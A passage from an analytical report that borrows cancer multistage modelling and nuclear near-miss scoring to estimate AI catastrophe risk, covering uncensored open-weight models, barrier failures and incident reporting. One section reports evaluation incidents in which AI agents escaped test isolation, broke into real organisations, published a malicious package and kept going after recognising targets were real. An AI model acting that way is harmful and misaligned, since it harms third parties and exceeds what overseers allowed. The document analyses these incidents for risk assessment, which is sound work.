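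This isn't yet an estimate of the net growth in the cancer model. Some of the new models come from people who removed the safeguards from another model, which is a new first failure. Others are altered or repackaged versions of an existing uncensored model, which is growth of a clone. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, counts 3,471 *original* uncensored models and reports that redistribution keeps such models in circulation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. The three studies count different things, so an assessor can't combine their totals into a growth curve.

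There is little sign that uncensored models are being withdrawn effectively. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them under its content policy, labelling them as not for all audiences. Stokel-Walker reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. Removing every model from the site would still leave the copies on people's own computers, and the models in the 2025 study had an average of 15,461 downloads each.

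Slowing further copying may be easier. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. Of these, 43 per cent have instructions that mention Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, and 14 per cent refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. A few model families also account for a disproportionate share of later use. By acting, a small number of distributors and developers could therefore affect many future copies, although determined users can share the files in other ways.

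Uncensored copies only partly meet the third condition. They have no common off switch, but the chance of the last failure depends mostly on who is using the copy. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious, and even most malicious uses fall far short of a catastrophe. A copy used to write erotic fiction adds almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack, and one attacker with ten copies does not pose the risk of ten attackers. Multiplying the number of downloads by one fixed failure rate would therefore greatly overstate the danger. An assessor should estimate how many people who are able and willing to cause a catastrophe gain access to a capable model, and how often barriers outside the model, such as the screening of DNA orders, would stop them.

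## Reading the number of stages from the timing of events

The calculations so far start from known barriers and work out how the risk rises with time. Cancer researchers had to work backwards, because they knew when people fell ill but could not see what had changed inside the cells. They inferred the number of stages from how the disease rate rises with age. Someone who sees AI incidents but not the safeguards behind them could try the same method, though its estimates for cancer range from two stages to fourteen.

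### From a cancer registry to a number of stages

A cancer registry records the cases diagnosed in an area. The usual procedure for estimating the number of stages from its records has six steps.

1. Count the cases in each age band, and the people at risk. In *Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling*, which uses American lung cancer data, the bands are five years wide. The rate in a band is the number of cases divided by the number of people and by the width of the band. People who die of something else stop counting as at risk.
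2. Write down the hazard *h(t)* that the model predicts, leaving its rates unknown.
3. Multiply the hazard by the years that people spent at risk in each band, which gives the expected number of cases *E*. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing exactly *o* cases follows the Poisson distribution, E^o·exp(−E)/o!. Suppose a band contains seven cases. A model that expects four gives this a chance of 6 per cent and a model that expects eight gives it 14 per cent, so the band favours the second model by a factor of 2.3.
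4. Multiply these chances over all the bands. The product is the *likelihood*, *L*, and a computer searches for the rates that make it as large as possible.
5. Compare models with different numbers of stages. A common score is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2m − 2·ln L, where *m* is the number of quantities fitted. Lower is better, and the first term penalises a model for having more quantities to adjust.
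6. Check which quantities the data determine. Fix one of them at a series of values, refit the others each time, and see whether the fit gets worse. If it hardly changes, the quantity is not *identifiable*, meaning that the data cannot pin it down to a narrow range.

The simplest version needs only a ruler. If the hazard rises as t^(k−1), then

ln h = constant + (k − 1)·ln t

so a plot of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of age is a straight line, and its slope plus one is the number of stages.

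The hazard for the 1,000 hospitals with four lasting barriers and no repair is 0.061 per cent a year after one year, 6.2 per cent after five and 39 per cent after ten. The slope between years one and five is 2.9, which gives an estimate of 3.9 stages. The estimate falls to 3.6 between years five and ten, and to 3.3 between years ten and twenty. The slope falls because the power law holds only while failures are rare, so the method gives slightly too few stages even with perfect data.

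Real data add chance variation. If a constant number of deployments run from the first day to time *T* and *n* events occur at times t₁ to tₙ, the best estimate under the power law is

k = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

with a standard error of about k/√n. With four stages and 100 events, the 95 per cent range runs from 3.2 to 4.8. Narrowing it to half a stage either way takes about 250 events.

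### Seven stages, then four, then three

Armitage and Doll found slopes from 4.97 to 6.48, which give between 6.0 and 7.5 changes, and they settled on six or seven. Their youngest age groups contained few deaths. For stomach cancer in women, the standard error was 18 per cent of the death rate at ages 25 to 29 but 2 per cent at ages 70 to 74.

Their own later model, with two stages and growing clones, produced almost the same curve. In 2002 Georg Luebeck and Suresh Moolgavkar combined the two ideas for colorectal cancer. In their model a cell passes some slow stages first, then starts to multiply, and one of its descendants undergoes the last change. They tried versions with two to five stages and found that four fitted best. Lian and Durrett (2018), in *A new look at multi-stage models of cancer incidence*, list the fitted rates for women:

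| Change | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Second | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third | | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | **6.3** | **0.9** |
| Fourth | | | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | **0.9** |
| Fifth | | | | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the four-stage model, each of the first two changes happens to a given cell about once in a million years, while the third takes two months on average. That is far too fast for a mutation, so researchers suggested that the third change might be a chemical modification that switches a gene on or off, or some passing event.

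Lian and Durrett interpret the table differently. A stage that takes two months in a process lasting decades hardly affects the timing, so the four-stage and five-stage models each have in effect only three stages. In the two-stage model, very low rates compensate for the missing stage. All four curves fit very well, and the three-stage and five-stage curves are almost identical. Lian and Durrett conclude that such fits have "very little power" to determine the number of stages unless researchers restrict the rates to realistic values. Judging by how realistic the rates are, they prefer the three-stage model.

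The straight line on the log-log plot was only a rough description. In American registry data, the rates of colorectal and pancreatic cancer rise exponentially until about age 60 and linearly after that. Meza and colleagues explained the linear phase in 2008. Lian and Durrett show that every model of this kind with three or more stages ends in a linear phase, so researchers can't infer the number of stages from its slope.

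Sequencing the DNA of tumours gave researchers another way to count the stages. A *driver mutation* helps a cell towards cancer, unlike the many harmless mutations that accumulate alongside it. In *Only three driver gene mutations are required* (2015), Tomasetti and colleagues compared groups of patients who had the same type of cancer but different mutation rates. Lian and Durrett report that in people whose cells cannot properly correct DNA copying errors, colon tumours had about eight times as many mutations, and colon cancer was 114 times as common. If each required change happens eight times as fast, two changes raise the cancer rate 64-fold, three raise it 512-fold and seven raise it about two million-fold. The observed increase lies between the figures for two and three changes, far below the figure for seven. Tomasetti and colleagues concluded that three driver mutations are enough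 for the most common types of lung and colon cancer.

Even a direct count depends on what one counts. *Mathematical modeling the order of driver gene mutations in colorectal cancer* models three driver genes but counts five hits, because two of the genes stop working only when both copies are lost. Only about 15 per cent of colorectal cancers have changes in all three genes, so no single list describes every patient. In *Cancer Genome Landscapes*, Vogelstein, Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number of driver-gene mutations in a typical tumour at two to eight, a range that includes nearly every earlier answer. The review *What can we learn from the population incidence of cancer?* (2007) said that the simple shape of the age curves had provoked "many bold but often misguided conclusions". It also said that researchers had never agreed on the number of stages, and they still have not.

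### Three models of pancreatic cancer

Brouwer and colleagues examined what researchers can determine from such data. They fitted models with two, three and four stages to data on pancreatic cancer in American men from 1973 to 2012. In each model, cells multiply only before the last change.

The four-stage model had the lowest AIC, 72.3 below the three-stage model and 177.7 below the two-stage model. By the usual conversion, exp(72.3/2), four stages are favoured over three by about five million billion to one. Yet the three models' curves are almost identical. The comparison assumes that cases scatter around the true curve only by chance. With so many cases, a tiny difference in fit can produce a very large difference in AIC, even if it comes from something that none of the models includes, such as a change in diagnosis. Brouwer and colleagues doubt that the four-stage model captures anything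 real that the others miss.

They then checked which quantities were identifiable from the fit. Each model had only three: the net growth rate of the altered cells, a quantity that reflects the rate of the last change, and the product of all the earlier rates. They could raise one early rate over a wide range without worsening the fit, as long as they lowered another to keep the product the same.

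While failures are rare, the hazard from the hospitals' barriers also depends only on the product of their failure rates. In the cancer models, the individual values of the early rates affect only the late part of the curve, which begins at ages far beyond the human lifespan.

The product was stable. For the four-stage model it was 1.88 × 10⁻⁵, the same value that Meza and colleagues found in 2008 with data up to 2004. The 2008 study also reported a separate value for the fast third step, but Brouwer and colleagues found that this value lies exactly where the fit starts to get worse. The fitting program had therefore probably stopped at the edge of a range of values that fit equally well. Luebeck and Moolgavkar's value for the fast step in colorectal cancer is similar. The theory of two rare events followed by a frequent one may therefore rest on a side effect of the fitting program.

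The originally published 95 per cent ranges were too narrow because the calculation used a wrong threshold. *Correction* (Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg, 2017) gives new ranges, some about eight times as wide, and the table uses these. The last column is approximately αμ/(α − β), in the symbols of the two-stage model.

| Model | AIC above the best | Net growth rate of altered cells, per year | Last-change quantity, × 10⁻⁶ |
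|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 177.7 | 0.129 (0.126 to 0.132) | 6.2 (5.6 to 6.9) |
| Three stages | 72.3 | 0.138 (0.134 to 0.142) | 15.7 (13.8 to 17.6) |
| Four stages | 0 | 0.150 (0.143 to 0.157) | 45.9 (39.0 to 53.2) |

Even after the correction, no range in either of the last two columns overlaps the one below it. Each range allows for chance but assumes its model is right. Changing the model shifts the growth rate by more than the ranges allow for, and changes the last-change quantity by a factor of seven. An assessor who reported only one row with its range would badly understate the uncertainty.

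### Hidden differences between people

All these models assume that everyone is equally prone to cancer. In reality, the most vulnerable people tend to get it first. Those who remain are less vulnerable on average, so the cancer rate can level off or fall even though no individual's risk has dropped.

*Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling* analyzes lung cancer data in which the rate peaks at around age 80 and then declines. Its multistage model, whose hazard can only rise, fitted very badly. A *mixture model*, which adds up the curves of two or more hidden groups, fitted very well with a small high-risk group and a large group that is almost immune. The number of stages was assumed in this fit rather than estimated from the data. In theory the curve determines this number, but only through its shape close to birth, when there are practically no cases.

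Allowing for hidden differences between people usually raises the estimated number of stages, because the stages no longer have to account for the rate levelling off in old age. Kravchenko, Akushevich and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Number of Stages in Development of Squamous Cell and Adenocarcinomas*, let the risk vary smoothly from person to person and fitted their model to 26 types of cancer. They found about 6 stages for ovarian cancer and about 14 for prostate cancer. In their model a person, rather than a cell, passes through the stages, so they warn that these stages do not correspond exactly to Armitage and Doll's.

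Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, start from the observation that after a woman's first breast cancer diagnosis, her chance of cancer in the other breast stays high and constant for decades, whatever her age at diagnosis. They found the same pattern in kidney cancer. Of 140,566 first cases, 2,316 were followed by cancer in the other kidney at least a year later, at a steady rate. A constant hazard indicates that a single step remains. Yasui and Liu therefore suppose that each person's risk climbs as a power of age until it reaches a plateau, and that more vulnerable people get there earlier. The rate in the whole population keeps rising because more people reach the plateau. When they fitted this model to pancreatic cancer in women, 7, 10 and 13 stages fit about equally well.

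Pancreatic cancer thus has at least four published answers.

| Study | Assumption | Stages in pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Armitage and Doll | Constant rates, no growth | About 7 |
| Brouwer and colleagues | Altered cells multiply | 4 fits best, with 2 and 3 almost indistinguishable by eye |
| Kravchenko and colleagues | Risk varies between people | 10.0, with a standard error of 0.1 |
| Yasui and Liu | Risk varies and reaches a plateau | 7, 10 or 13 in women |

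The last three studies used the same American registry programme, though not the same years or sexes. *Mutator/Hypermutable Fetal/Juvenile Metakaryotic Stem Cells and Human Colorectal Carcinogenesis* found a similar result for colorectal cancer. It tried 25 combinations of the numbers of changes before and after growth begins, and all 25 fitted well.

An assessor could misjudge an AI fleet in the same ways. The next table shows the results of the ruler method for five versions of the 1,000 hospitals, using a line through the rates after one year and after ten years.

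| What happens in the fleet | Stages the line would suggest |
|---|---|
| Four lasting barriers, the same everywhere | 3.8 |
| The same, but in one hospital in ten every barrier fails ten times as fast | 2.3 |
| The same as the first row, plus a common cause behind one barrier failure in a thousand | 2.3 |
| Four barriers, with each failure repaired within three months on average | 1.0 |
| One barrier with a constant failure rate, in a fleet that doubles every year, if the assessor plots the number of events | 3.7 |

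In the second row, the careless hospitals cause almost all the early catastrophes, and more than half of these hospitals have had one by the tenth year. In the third row, the common cause accounts for most of the catastrophes in the early years, which raises the left end of the line. Both situations give the same estimate of the number of stages, although they call for different remedies.

The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because lists of AI incidents usually include the number of incidents each year but not the number of systems running. Nothing accumulates in that row's fleet, yet its plot looks much like the plot for four lasting barriers. Dividing the incident counts by the number of deployments removes this error, but not the extra stages that appear when failure rates rise with time.

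### Six steps to motor neurone disease

Researchers have also applied the method to other diseases. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Al-Chalabi, Calvo and Chio (2014), in *Analysis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis as a multistep process*, plotted 6,274 cases from five European registers on a log-log scale. The overall slope was 4.8, so they proposed that the disease takes six steps.

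The overall slope barely depends on the ages included. Without the youngest and oldest groups it is 5.1, which still gives about six steps. However, the registers differ more when those groups are excluded. The slope is 4.4 in the English register (95 per cent range 3.7 to 5.1) and 5.8 in the Scottish one (5.4 to 6.2). Taken literally, these slopes would mean that the same disease takes at least one more step to develop in Scotland than in England.

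Better support came from a comparison like Knudson's. *The multistep hypothesis of ALS revisited* grouped Italian patients by inherited mutation. The slope was 4.65 for all patients but 2.22 for the 74 with a mutation in the gene *C9orf72*, which suggests three steps instead of six. Data from an Irish register showed a similar pattern. This would be expected if carriers are born with some of the steps already complete, though one mutation would have to replace three steps, while the inherited mutation in retinoblastoma replaces only one.

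Supporters became more confident, and Ziser, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) titled an article *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis established as a multistep process across phenotypes*. Foffani, Urso and colleagues (2026), in *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, call it a logical error to conclude that there are six steps from a straight line on a log-log plot, even though six steps would produce such a line.

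They also dispute that the line is straight. They compared the power law with an exponential curve, which would be expected if damage builds up continuously. The two are very hard to tell apart by eye. Even if the rate rose exactly exponentially over the ages they considered, a power law would explain 98.9 per cent of the variation. On the data from the 2014 study, the power law explained 97.9 per cent of the variation and the exponential explained 99.3 per cent. In three sets of data, the evidence favoured the exponential by factors of about 9, 44 and 23,000.

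Foffani and colleagues used only ages below 60, because above that the rate of ALS stops accelerating and neither curve applies. They read most of their data off published graphs, but checked the results against the original numbers where they had them. As a control, they ran the same test on Armitage and Doll's cancer data, and it favoured the power law by a factor of about 26. On a scale where 0 is a power law and 1 is an exponential, ALS came out between 1.0 and 1.2 and cancer at 0.4, so the cancer curve was not a perfect power law.

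The result is strong evidence against a fixed sequence of steps at constant rates, but not against every model with stages. Armitage and Doll's two-stage model also produces an exponential rise, because the altered cells multiply. Eisen still defends five or six steps in *Exploring the ALS Multistep Model* (2026), but accepts that nobody has observed them. Until someone identifies the steps in ALS, the slope is nearly the only evidence for their number.

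### Which AI failures happen often enough

An assessor cannot fit a curve to AI catastrophes because there have been none, but lesser failures may be frequent enough to fit one. The table shows what the 1,000 hospitals would produce in ten years. The third column gives the average number of stages the formula would estimate, and the last column gives the 95 per cent range of the estimates.

| Outcome in a hospital | Expected number | Stages estimated | Range |
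|---|---|---|---|
| At least two barriers down | 153 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| At least three barriers down | 21 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| All four down (catastrophe) | 1 | No estimate possible | |

Only the first outcome is common enough to give a useful estimate, and the estimate applies only to that outcome. It would still be about two whether each hospital's agent needed one more failure or five more to cause a catastrophe, as long as the assessor defined the outcome by the same four barriers. An assessor therefore cannot use a curve fitted to minor incidents to count the barriers that still stand between those incidents and a catastrophe.

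An operator who knows when each barrier failed can measure the failure rates directly and does not need the slope. The method would mainly help outsiders, such as an insurer or a regulator, who learn about an agent's unauthorised purchases or deleted files but do not know the state of its safeguards.

To estimate the number of stages, researchers would need a record of every deployment, including those with no incident. Without those, they can't calculate the time at risk. For each deployment, the record should contain the date it started, the date it ended or left the study, how heavily people used it, which version of the model it ran, and the date of any incident. The record must also show when staff inspected or replaced a barrier, since a replaced barrier starts again as new.

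The start dates also matter because, if a company improves its agent every year, its oldest deployments may have begun with the weakest barriers. A plot of incidents by age would then mix the effect of ageing with the effect of weaker initial barriers. Similarly, Armitage and Doll found fewer lung cancer deaths than expected among the oldest people, who belonged to generations that had smoked less. The shortfall disappeared when they followed people born in the same years. The assessor should likewise compare deployments that started at about the same time, and allow for updates that reach all of them on the same day.

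With such a record, the slope could help show whether failures are accumulating, which is a more modest question than how many barriers there are. If the hazard per deployment clearly rises with age, and neither heavier use nor a new model version explains the rise, then failures are probably accumulating unnoticed and inspections are worth paying for. A flat hazard is harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff repair failures quickly, that a common cause dominates, or that every request faces the same filters afresh.

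A comparison between groups, like the one Tomasetti and colleagues made, would probably be better evidence of how many failures are needed. Suppose that in 500 of the hospitals every barrier fails twice as often, because people use the agent twice as much. Over five years, at least two barriers would fail in about 76 of these hospitals and about 24 of the other 500, a ratio of 3.2. If the outcome needed only one failure, the ratio would be below 2, and if it needed three, it would be about 6.4. Chance could move the observed ratio between about 2.0 and 5.1, so a tenth as many hospitals would be too few. The comparison also assumes that heavier use raises every barrier's failure rate equally and that the two groups do not differ in other ways. Unlike a slope, it does not require knowing the true shape of the curve, and an update that reaches both groups on the same day should distort it less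 because both are affected.

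## Estimating the risk before any catastrophe has happened

Cancer registries record many thousands of cases among millions of people, but no AI catastrophe has been recorded, and there is only one world to observe. The absence of catastrophes so far only weakly limits how high the risk could be. Events that stopped short of catastrophe can narrow the estimate further.

### What an empty record can prove

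If a catastrophe has a constant hazard of *h* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is exp(−hT). This falls to 5 per cent when *hT* is about 3, so after *T* clean years an assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that

h ≤ 3/T a year

ChatGPT came out about four years ago, in November 2022. If the hazard were constant, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only hazards above 0.75 a year, equivalent to an annual chance of catastrophe above 53 per cent. Ruling out a hazard of 1 per cent a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

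Counting each deployment separately doesn't solve this problem. Five years without a catastrophe at 1,000 hospitals make 5,000 hospital-years, so the upper limit on the risk for one hospital is 0.06 per cent a year. For all 1,000 together, the limit is 0.6 catastrophes a year, the same as if we had counted only the five years and not the hospitals.

Nuclear power has a much longer record, but even that record proves little by itself. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) calculates that if core damage (the melting of reactor fuel) happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the industry would have had an 86 per cent chance of avoiding it for its first 15,000 reactor-years. A perfect record of that length would only have shown that the rate was below one in 5,000, while safety guidelines allow old plants one in 10,000. Five commercial reactors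 have actually melted, three of them at Fukushima, a rate of about one in 3,000 reactor-years.

The limit of 3/T also fails if the hazard is rising. With four lasting barriers, the hazard rises as the cube of time, and its present level could be as high as 12/T. After five years without a catastrophe, the limit is therefore 2.4 a year instead of 0.6, and we could expect up to 45 catastrophes in the next five years, compared with 3 if the hazard were constant. If a new model suddenly raises the hazard, the years before its release don't tell us how high the new level could be.

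### Growths that are not yet cancer

Doctors can observe some of the stages before cancer. Colorectal cancer can develop from polyps, and Brouwer and colleagues mention that many oesophageal cancers begin with a change called Barrett's oesophagus. Researchers can use such observations to estimate rates separately when data on cancer incidence by age give only their product.

Suppose each person in one group develops a new clone of altered cells every year, and each altered cell turns malignant at a rate of one in 100 million a year. In another group, each person develops a clone once every 100 years, but the cells turn malignant at 100 times the rate. If the clones grow equally fast, the two groups have the same cancer rate at every age, as long as cancer is rare. A scan would distinguish the groups because people in the first have 100 times as many clones.

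| Observation | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Number of growths at each age | How often clones start and survive |
| Change in size between two scans | Net growth rate |
| Cancers among growths that doctors leave in place | Rate of the last change |
| Mutated clones in healthy tissue | How common the early changes are in people without cancer |

If the number of cells in a growth doubles between two scans five years apart, its net growth rate is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.14 a year. These data are biased because scans miss the smallest growths, and doctors usually remove the polyps they find, so nobody learns what those would have become.

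Surveys of healthy tissue have found mutated clones in normal skin and oesophagus, which cancer registries don't record. If such clones are common and cancer is rare, later steps must account for much of the rarity. Similarly, an inspector who found a tenth of all AI monitors switched off, and no catastrophe, could infer that the safety record depended on something other than the monitors. The other barriers might have prevented a catastrophe, or nothing dangerous might have happened yet.

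### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

A *near miss* is an event in which some barriers failed and at least one held. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats near misses as particularly severe *precursors*, which are events that could form part of an accident. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began scoring precursors in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

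The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Nuclear plants must report certain failures by law, and analysts pick out the reports that might matter. In a computer model of the plant, they mark whatever failed as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. They then calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. If a part was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much this increased the chance of core damage over the whole time the part was broken.

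An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling. That event scored six in 1,000.

How long a failure lasts matters as much as the failure itself. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and the analysts treat it as having been broken since the last test it passed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives an exposure of 274 days for a faulty ventilation control in a generator room.

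The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) applies this method to a storm that damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, but operators bypassed it, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. The event's score was eight in 10,000. In the most likely path to core damage, which made up 35 per cent of the score, both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems would fail, and operators would not restore power within half an hour.

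According to the NRC, this was the first precursor above one in 10,000 since 2012. Yet the slides for the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* report that there were no violations and that emergency systems stayed functional. A well-run plant can get a bad score because the score measures how much protection was left.

### What the scores leave out

Some of the numbers behind a score are guesses. Duane Arnold also had portable pumps and generators, and without them the score would have been about ten times as high. The analysts assumed that this equipment fails three times as often as permanent equipment, although early industry data suggested that the pumps fail at least six times as often.

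A model can also omit the route to an accident that an event reveals. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 per cent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. The reports are incomplete too, because plants don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system with several. The programme also excludes security events, and analysts look back at most a year for other faults that overlapped with the one they are scoring.

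A few events can make up most of the total risk. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 per cent of it, so a reporting system that missed only those two would miss most of the risk.

Experts disagree about whether the scores show progress over time. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first study found 169 precursors among some 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16. Wheatley and colleagues, using the precursor record, also find a steep fall after Three Mile Island and attribute it to better equipment and learning. Sattison accepts that plants improved but warns against inferring overall trends from the reports, because the models and the rules for selecting events kept changing. Part of the fall may therefore be due to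 changes in method.

The first study also found that the results did not vary with the plant's age, as would be expected if regular tests and repairs stopped failures from accumulating.

### The same record for AI

No published method appears to score AI incidents in this way, but the nuclear procedure carries over fairly directly. For each event, an operator would record:

1. **The route.** Which catastrophe could this have led to, and by what further steps?
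2. **The state of every barrier on it.** Each one failed, held, was absent, or never came into play. A barrier that never came into play hasn't shown that it works.
3. **The exposure.** How many runs, requests or deployment-years took place under the same conditions, including those without an incident?
4. **The dates.** When did each failure begin, when did someone notice it, and how?
5. **The repair.** What changed afterwards, and in which deployments?

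The operator should set the rules for what counts as a precursor before looking at the events. Corcoran (2004) observes in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* that everybody can identify the precursors of a disaster once it has happened.

The last step is the score, which can be simple. Wheatley and colleagues report that the risk model of one Swiss plant has over 10,000 pages of documentation, and they propose simpler models that give scores to the nearest power of ten. Nobody has a detailed model of an AI catastrophe, so an AI developer would have to start with a simple one.

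### Three break-ins from a test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) contains enough detail to try such an estimate. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations.

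In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments.

In one scenario the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and took passwords and other data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In the third, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

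| Barrier | Shared name (4 runs) | Malicious package (1 run) | Scan (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Filters and monitoring used on released models | Absent by design | Absent by design | Absent by design |
| Model stops when the target proves real | Failed: it recognised this and went on | Failed: it suspected this and dismissed the thought | Held, but only after the break-in |
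| Outside security | Failed | Package removed after about an hour, too late for 15 systems | Failed |

Six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500, is not a useful failure rate, because four of the runs repeated the same scenario and all six resulted from a single misunderstanding. The isolation failure was lasting, so the rate should be calculated only from runs in which the internet was actually open. Anthropic does not give that number, and the rate among those runs could be far higher.

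The record has slightly more evidence on the models' own restraint. In five runs a model concluded that its target was real, and in one of those it stopped. If the five runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of stopping would be about 0.5 to 72 per cent, but four of them involved the same model and scenario. Anthropic notes that the model that stopped was the newest, but is cautious about drawing conclusions from three incidents.

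The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, so the earliest went unnoticed for about three to four months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed either. Live monitoring of the tests might have cut the delay to hours.

It is unclear how the incidents would score. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but an assessor would need to know how often those safeguards miss such attacks. A catastrophe would also require further steps beyond these incidents. Anthropic found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape, so counting the six runs as attempted takeovers would be a mistake. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, though the company was discussing an outside review with the evaluation organisation METR.

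### Who reports, and what

More disclosures followed within days. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 5 August that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) covers the British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

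Anthropic's incidents had begun in April, but the company looked for them only because of OpenAI's announcement, so plotting these events by publication date would make them look like a sudden outbreak in late July. A database of AI incidents compiled from news reports has this problem throughout, because its contents depend on when people looked and what journalists heard about. It also rarely records how many systems ran without trouble.

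Reporting laws can help only with failures that somebody has noticed. A duty to report failures within days of discovery would have produced no reports about Anthropic's tests before late July. A law that covers only serious harm would also leave out the events an assessor needs most, those in which one or two barriers failed.

Sattison describes a much more extensive reporting system in the nuclear industry. Plants must report failures and weakened safety functions in a standard format, even when nobody is hurt. Because the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and penalties are severe, Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". He adds that any such programme must deal with concerns about trade secrets and repercussions, which AI companies also have reason to hold.

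### From three failed barriers to four

With good records, an assessor can extrapolate from near misses to catastrophes. In an invented example, agents in a fleet attempt many dangerous actions in a year, and every action tests four barriers afresh. Exactly one barrier fails on 4,000 occasions, exactly two on 300, and exactly three on 10. No action gets past all four.

Assume for now that the barriers are independent and equally good. Let *r* be the odds that a barrier fails, meaning its failures divided by its successes. There are four ways for one barrier to fail, six for two, four for three and one for all four, so the expected counts are in the proportions

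4r : 6r² : 4r³ : r⁴

The drop from 4,000 to 300 gives an *r* of 0.05, and so does the drop from 300 to 10. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore 10 × 0.05/4, or 0.125 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 12 per cent. Written with the counts alone, where n₃ is the number of events with three failures, the estimate is

n₄ ≈ 3n₃² / (8n₂)

Someone who merely continued the last drop, a factor of 30, would get 0.33, nearly three times too high.

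The formula also works for lasting failures found by inspection. After five years, on average, 44 of the 1,000 hospitals have lost two barriers and 3.1 have lost three. From these counts, the formula gives 0.08 hospitals that have lost all four, the same as the full calculation.

If the barriers are independent but not equally good, the formula gives an upper limit. The counts can also be used to check the assumptions. If the barriers are independent and the actions are equally difficult, n₁n₃/n₂² should be no more than 4/9, apart from chance. A clearly higher value suggests shared causes, actions of unequal difficulty or uneven reporting. The invented counts give exactly 4/9, which is consistent with the assumptions.

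Passing is not enough, because the rows of the next table would all produce the same or nearly the same recorded counts, but very different expected numbers of catastrophes.

| What is really happening | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|
| Complete reports, independent barriers | 0.13 |
| Half of all events go unreported | 0.25 |
| Staff overlook minor events: three-quarters of those with one failure and half of those with two go unreported | 0.06 |
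| Companies hide serious events: half of those with two failures and three-quarters of those with three go unreported | 1.0 |
| A common cause that defeats all four barriers accounts for one barrier failure in a thousand | 1.3 |
| After the year's events, repairs halve every barrier's failure rate | 0.008 next year |

The barriers therefore look worse than they are if minor events go unreported, and much better if serious ones do.

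A common cause that defeats all four barriers is harder to account for, because it leads to catastrophe the first time it occurs and so leaves no near misses. A common cause that defeats only two or three barriers shows up as an excess of events in which those barriers fail together, and an assessor could treat that excess as a warning about causes that might defeat all four.

Repairing barriers can make past failure counts a poor guide to future risk. Halving the failure rates of all four barriers cuts the risk to a sixteenth, so last year's counts would greatly overstate next year's risk. But if staff only block the particular actions that got through, and similar ones still work, the risk hardly changes. Staff therefore have to record whether each repair lowered a barrier's overall failure rate or only blocked particular actions.

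The estimate also depends on whether the barriers act in sequence. If they do, the barriers after the one that stops an action go untested, and 4,000, 300 and 10 are the numbers of actions that got past one, two and three barriers before the next one stopped them. If the fourth barrier is about as effective as the second or third, those counts imply roughly 0.3 to 0.8 catastrophes a year.

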